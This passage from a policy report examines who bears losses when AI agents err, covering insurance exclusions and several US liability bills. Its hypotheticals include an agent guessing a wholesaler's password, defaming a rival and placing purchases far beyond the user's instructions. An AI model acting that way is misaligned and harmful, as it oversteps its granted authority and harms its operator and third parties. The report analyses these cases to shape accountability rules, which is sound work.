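The calculation works only if the losses are independent. A house fire in Ohio doesn't make one in Oregon more likely, but one faulty update can reach every customer at once. If it cost 100,000 customers $40,000 each, the losses would total $4 billion. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate how often agents fail.

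Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for other business policies, including professional liability.

An AI exclusion can leave Tom worse off without him noticing. General liability policies commonly cover defamation in a business's advertising, so his might have paid when his agent falsely accused a rival of selling diseased plants. With the exclusion, he could have to pay the rival $40,000 himself. Even without it, the policy probably wouldn't have covered the unwanted flowers, because it mainly covers other people's claims for injury or damage.

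Specialist insurance for AI products is starting to appear. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling policies, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI product performs worse than expected. These policies suit businesses that can document how well a system worked at the start, which small businesses such as florists rarely can.

Insurance changes who pays, but it improves oversight only if the price or conditions of the policy reward better oversight. An insurer could charge Tom less if he sets a weekly spending limit, and charge a developer less if its monitor catches more dangerous actions. If the premium stays the same whatever they do, both have less reason to be careful. If the developer bought the cover, people like Tom would also not have to find out whether their own policies exclude AI.

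### The AI LEAD Act

The contracts above depend on developers agreeing to them, whereas several US bills would impose new responsibilities. Of these, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, targets disclaimers most directly.

Title II of the bill would prohibit a developer from using contract language that waives rights, rules out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm caused by its product, and courts could not enforce such language. Tom's $240 cap on a $40,000 loss looks clearly unreasonable, and the rule would probably also cover compulsory arbitration and bans on class actions. But the bill doesn't define "unreasonably", so a court might accept the $60,000 cap for a retailer that spends $5,000 a month.

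Removing a cap achieves little if the customer has no claim, so Title I creates several. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise. It would also be strictly liable for harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The bill counts financial injury as harm, unlike the EU's product liability rules, so Tom could seek to recover the price of his flowers. To prove careless design, he would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A pause before any order many times larger than usual would be a good candidate for that alternative.

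The definition of an express promise is also broad, covering any "material, positive statement" about the product. A customer could therefore argue that "you're always in control" was a promise and that the agent's actions broke it.

The bill gives operators substantial protection from outsiders' claims. An operator is liable as a developer only if they substantially modify the AI system or intentionally misuse it. If an outsider sues both the operator and the developer, the court must release the operator on request, provided that the operator neither modified nor misused the system and the developer is before the court and able to pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the operator can owe everything the developer would have owed. An operator who uses a small foreign start-up's system would therefore take on much more risk than one who uses a large American company's.

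The bill has gaps. Only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals can bring the new federal claim, so a florist's shop that is a company seems unable to sue, although the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses. Title II also doesn't mention indemnities, so a developer that has paid Tom's rival could argue that it accepted its liability in full and is only collecting on Tom's promise to reimburse it.

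A model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) would address this more directly by voiding contracts between businesses that shift liability away from a frontier developer, meaning one that builds the most advanced models. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, which normally lets a victim collect the whole sum from any of them. Each one's share would depend on how much it contributed to the harm. In its case for a second model bill, the institute argues that the smaller firms now accepting this liability have little ability to test or fix the model.

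### Bills on hacking, third parties and shopping agents

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, is much narrower. It would amend the main US hacking law, which currently requires proof of intent. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes different tests for operators and developers. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. Both could face civil and criminal liability.

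These tests match responsibility to knowledge and control better than most contracts do. When Tom's agent guesses the password to a wholesaler's price list, Tom is not liable if he had no idea that it might. The developer is liable if it should have foreseen the problem and didn't take reasonable precautions. If the developer did take them, the wholesaler may have nobody to sue. The bill also doesn't cover moved meetings or unwanted flowers.

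Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would cover some of what is left. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, so it might help a wholesaler or a client more than the operator. The operator's position would depend heavily on whether the final text stops developers from using an indemnity to recover what they pay in damages.

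S. 5051, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, covers agents that consumers use for tasks such as shopping. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, platforms would have to admit registered agents, and the agents' providers would accept duties that customers could not waive. These include following the user's instructions and expectations, avoiding self-dealing and foreseeable harm, acting with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keeping auditable records in real time. Of the four bills, it is the closest to the Loyal Agents proposal.

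The bill would also give users more control by having NIST, the federal standards institute, identify or develop ways to grant an agent limited permissions and withdraw them. The Federal Trade Commission could remove a provider from the register, and violations could lead to large civil penalties. But the bill is designed for agents that enter a platform through a separate channel, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser.

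More importantly for Carol, the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. If her agent buys ten coffee grinders instead of one, the provider may have broken its duty to follow instructions. The government could fine the provider, but Carol could still have to pay for the nine extra grinders.

| Bill | Latest known step | Who would face new liability | Main kind of harm |
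|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced on 29 September 2025 and sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee | Developers, and operators who modify or misuse the product | Injury, property damage, financial loss and severe distress |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced on 1 October 2026 | Developers without reasonable safeguards, and operators who knew of the danger | Hacking |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft released on 7 October 2026 | Developers, even careful ones | Harm caused by their agents |
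| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Introduced on 21 July 2026 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee | Providers of consumer agents | Disloyalty, carelessness and misuse of data |

Reports differ on whether senators have formally introduced the hacking bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that the senators "announced" it.

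None of these proposals is law. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced. Durbin is retiring, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed a bill that, as PYMNTS describes it, would let developers claim immunity when licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers, use their products. Developers could do so only if they publish a model card and key design specifications. This condition reflects the idea that responsibility requires knowledge. But a doctor can't predict from a specification what an agent will do with a particular patient's records, and the specification gives her no extra power to stop the agent.

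### Objections to moving responsibility

Developers that pay for more losses will charge higher prices, and low-risk customers may end up paying for high-risk ones. Suppose nine in ten customers use an agent only to draft text, with expected losses of $2 a year each, while the tenth lets it buy things, with expected losses of $200. If everyone pays the same amount to cover these losses, each customer pays $21.80 a year, which for most is nearly eleven times their own expected losses. A developer could avoid this by charging extra for an agent that can spend money. That would also encourage customers to turn the feature on only if they need it.

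The AI LEAD Act would apply to lawsuits filed after it becomes law, even if the harm came earlier. This is a problem because developers can't go back and raise their earlier prices to cover the new liability. The bill's findings also blame a chatbot for teenagers' deaths, and Bexis (2025), in a critical analysis on a legal blog, warns against building a federal framework on allegations that no court had yet decided.

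Broad developer liability could also discourage open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. Their developers can't add safeguards after release, and many users pay them nothing that could help cover claims. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defenses and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought they were more likely to do the opposite.

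Liability is less drastic than a ban, but strict liability might have a similar effect on a university laboratory that gives its model away. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer is not strictly liable for harm "solely caused" by someone else's substantial modification. But if a user removed the safeguards and an original defect also contributed to the harm, the laboratory could still be liable. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting strict liability to companies that sell or operate agents, or to the largest developers.

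Careless operators are a more serious problem for the bill. An operator who ignored warnings and gave an agent far too much access hasn't necessarily modified or intentionally misused it, so the court could have to release her from the federal case. She might still face a state negligence claim, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The bill also doesn't expressly reduce an award when the claimant was careless. Tom might recover the whole $40,000 even if he had turned off a spending limit rather than adjust it. A rule that reduced his award in proportion to his fault would give him some reason to be careful.

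Pearson (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, would protect users further with a "negligence shield", because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. The shield would be easy to defend for users who had set sensible limits. If it also covered users who hadn't, they would have no financial reason to spend two minutes setting a limit.

Developers also object that they can't see how customers use their agents. Anthropic could not know what PocketOS's token could do, and a developer can't tell from Ana's calendar which meetings matter. If developers were liable for everything, they might read customers' emails and files to protect themselves, and many customers would consider that worse than the occasional mistake.

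This is a good reason to leave some losses with the operator, especially those that depend on facts only she knows, but not the rest. A developer can foresee, without reading Tom's email, that an agent with a credit card might order too much, and it can build in a limit without knowing what he sells.

### What an individual user would gain

Many of the best remedies require bargaining power or staff. A large firm can demand logs, negotiate an indemnity and pay someone to use both. An individual benefits mainly from protections that apply without negotiation, such as safe default settings and provider duties that a customer can't waive.

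| Proposal | An individual such as Carol | A large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults and undo periods | Helps a great deal, because she needn't configure anything | Helps, though it may need to change them |
| Audit rights and trained reviewers | Out of reach | Helps |
| Negotiated indemnities and higher caps | Out of reach | Helps |
| Bounded duties in standard terms | Helps, if the cap doesn't make them worthless | Helps |
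| Insurance bought by the operator | Probably not worth the trouble | Helps, if the policy doesn't exclude AI |
| AI LEAD Act | Gives her a claim against the developer | Helps it to leave some lawsuits, but it may not be able to bring one |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Helps only if someone's agent hacks her | The same, though it has more systems to attack |
| CLAIM Act | Helps if someone else's agent harms her | The same |
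| S. 5051 | Gives her a loyal shopping agent, but not necessarily a refund | Not aimed at its own agents |

Even a good legal right may be worth little when the loss is small. Carol's nine unwanted grinders cost $810, and a lawyer would soon cost more. The AI LEAD Act would let her recover reasonable legal fees or join a class action, but either could take years. She would be better off if the developer promised to refund any purchase that clearly exceeded her instructions. The developer could check her claim against its records within minutes, and each refund would give the developer another reason to make the agent ask before buying ten of the same item.
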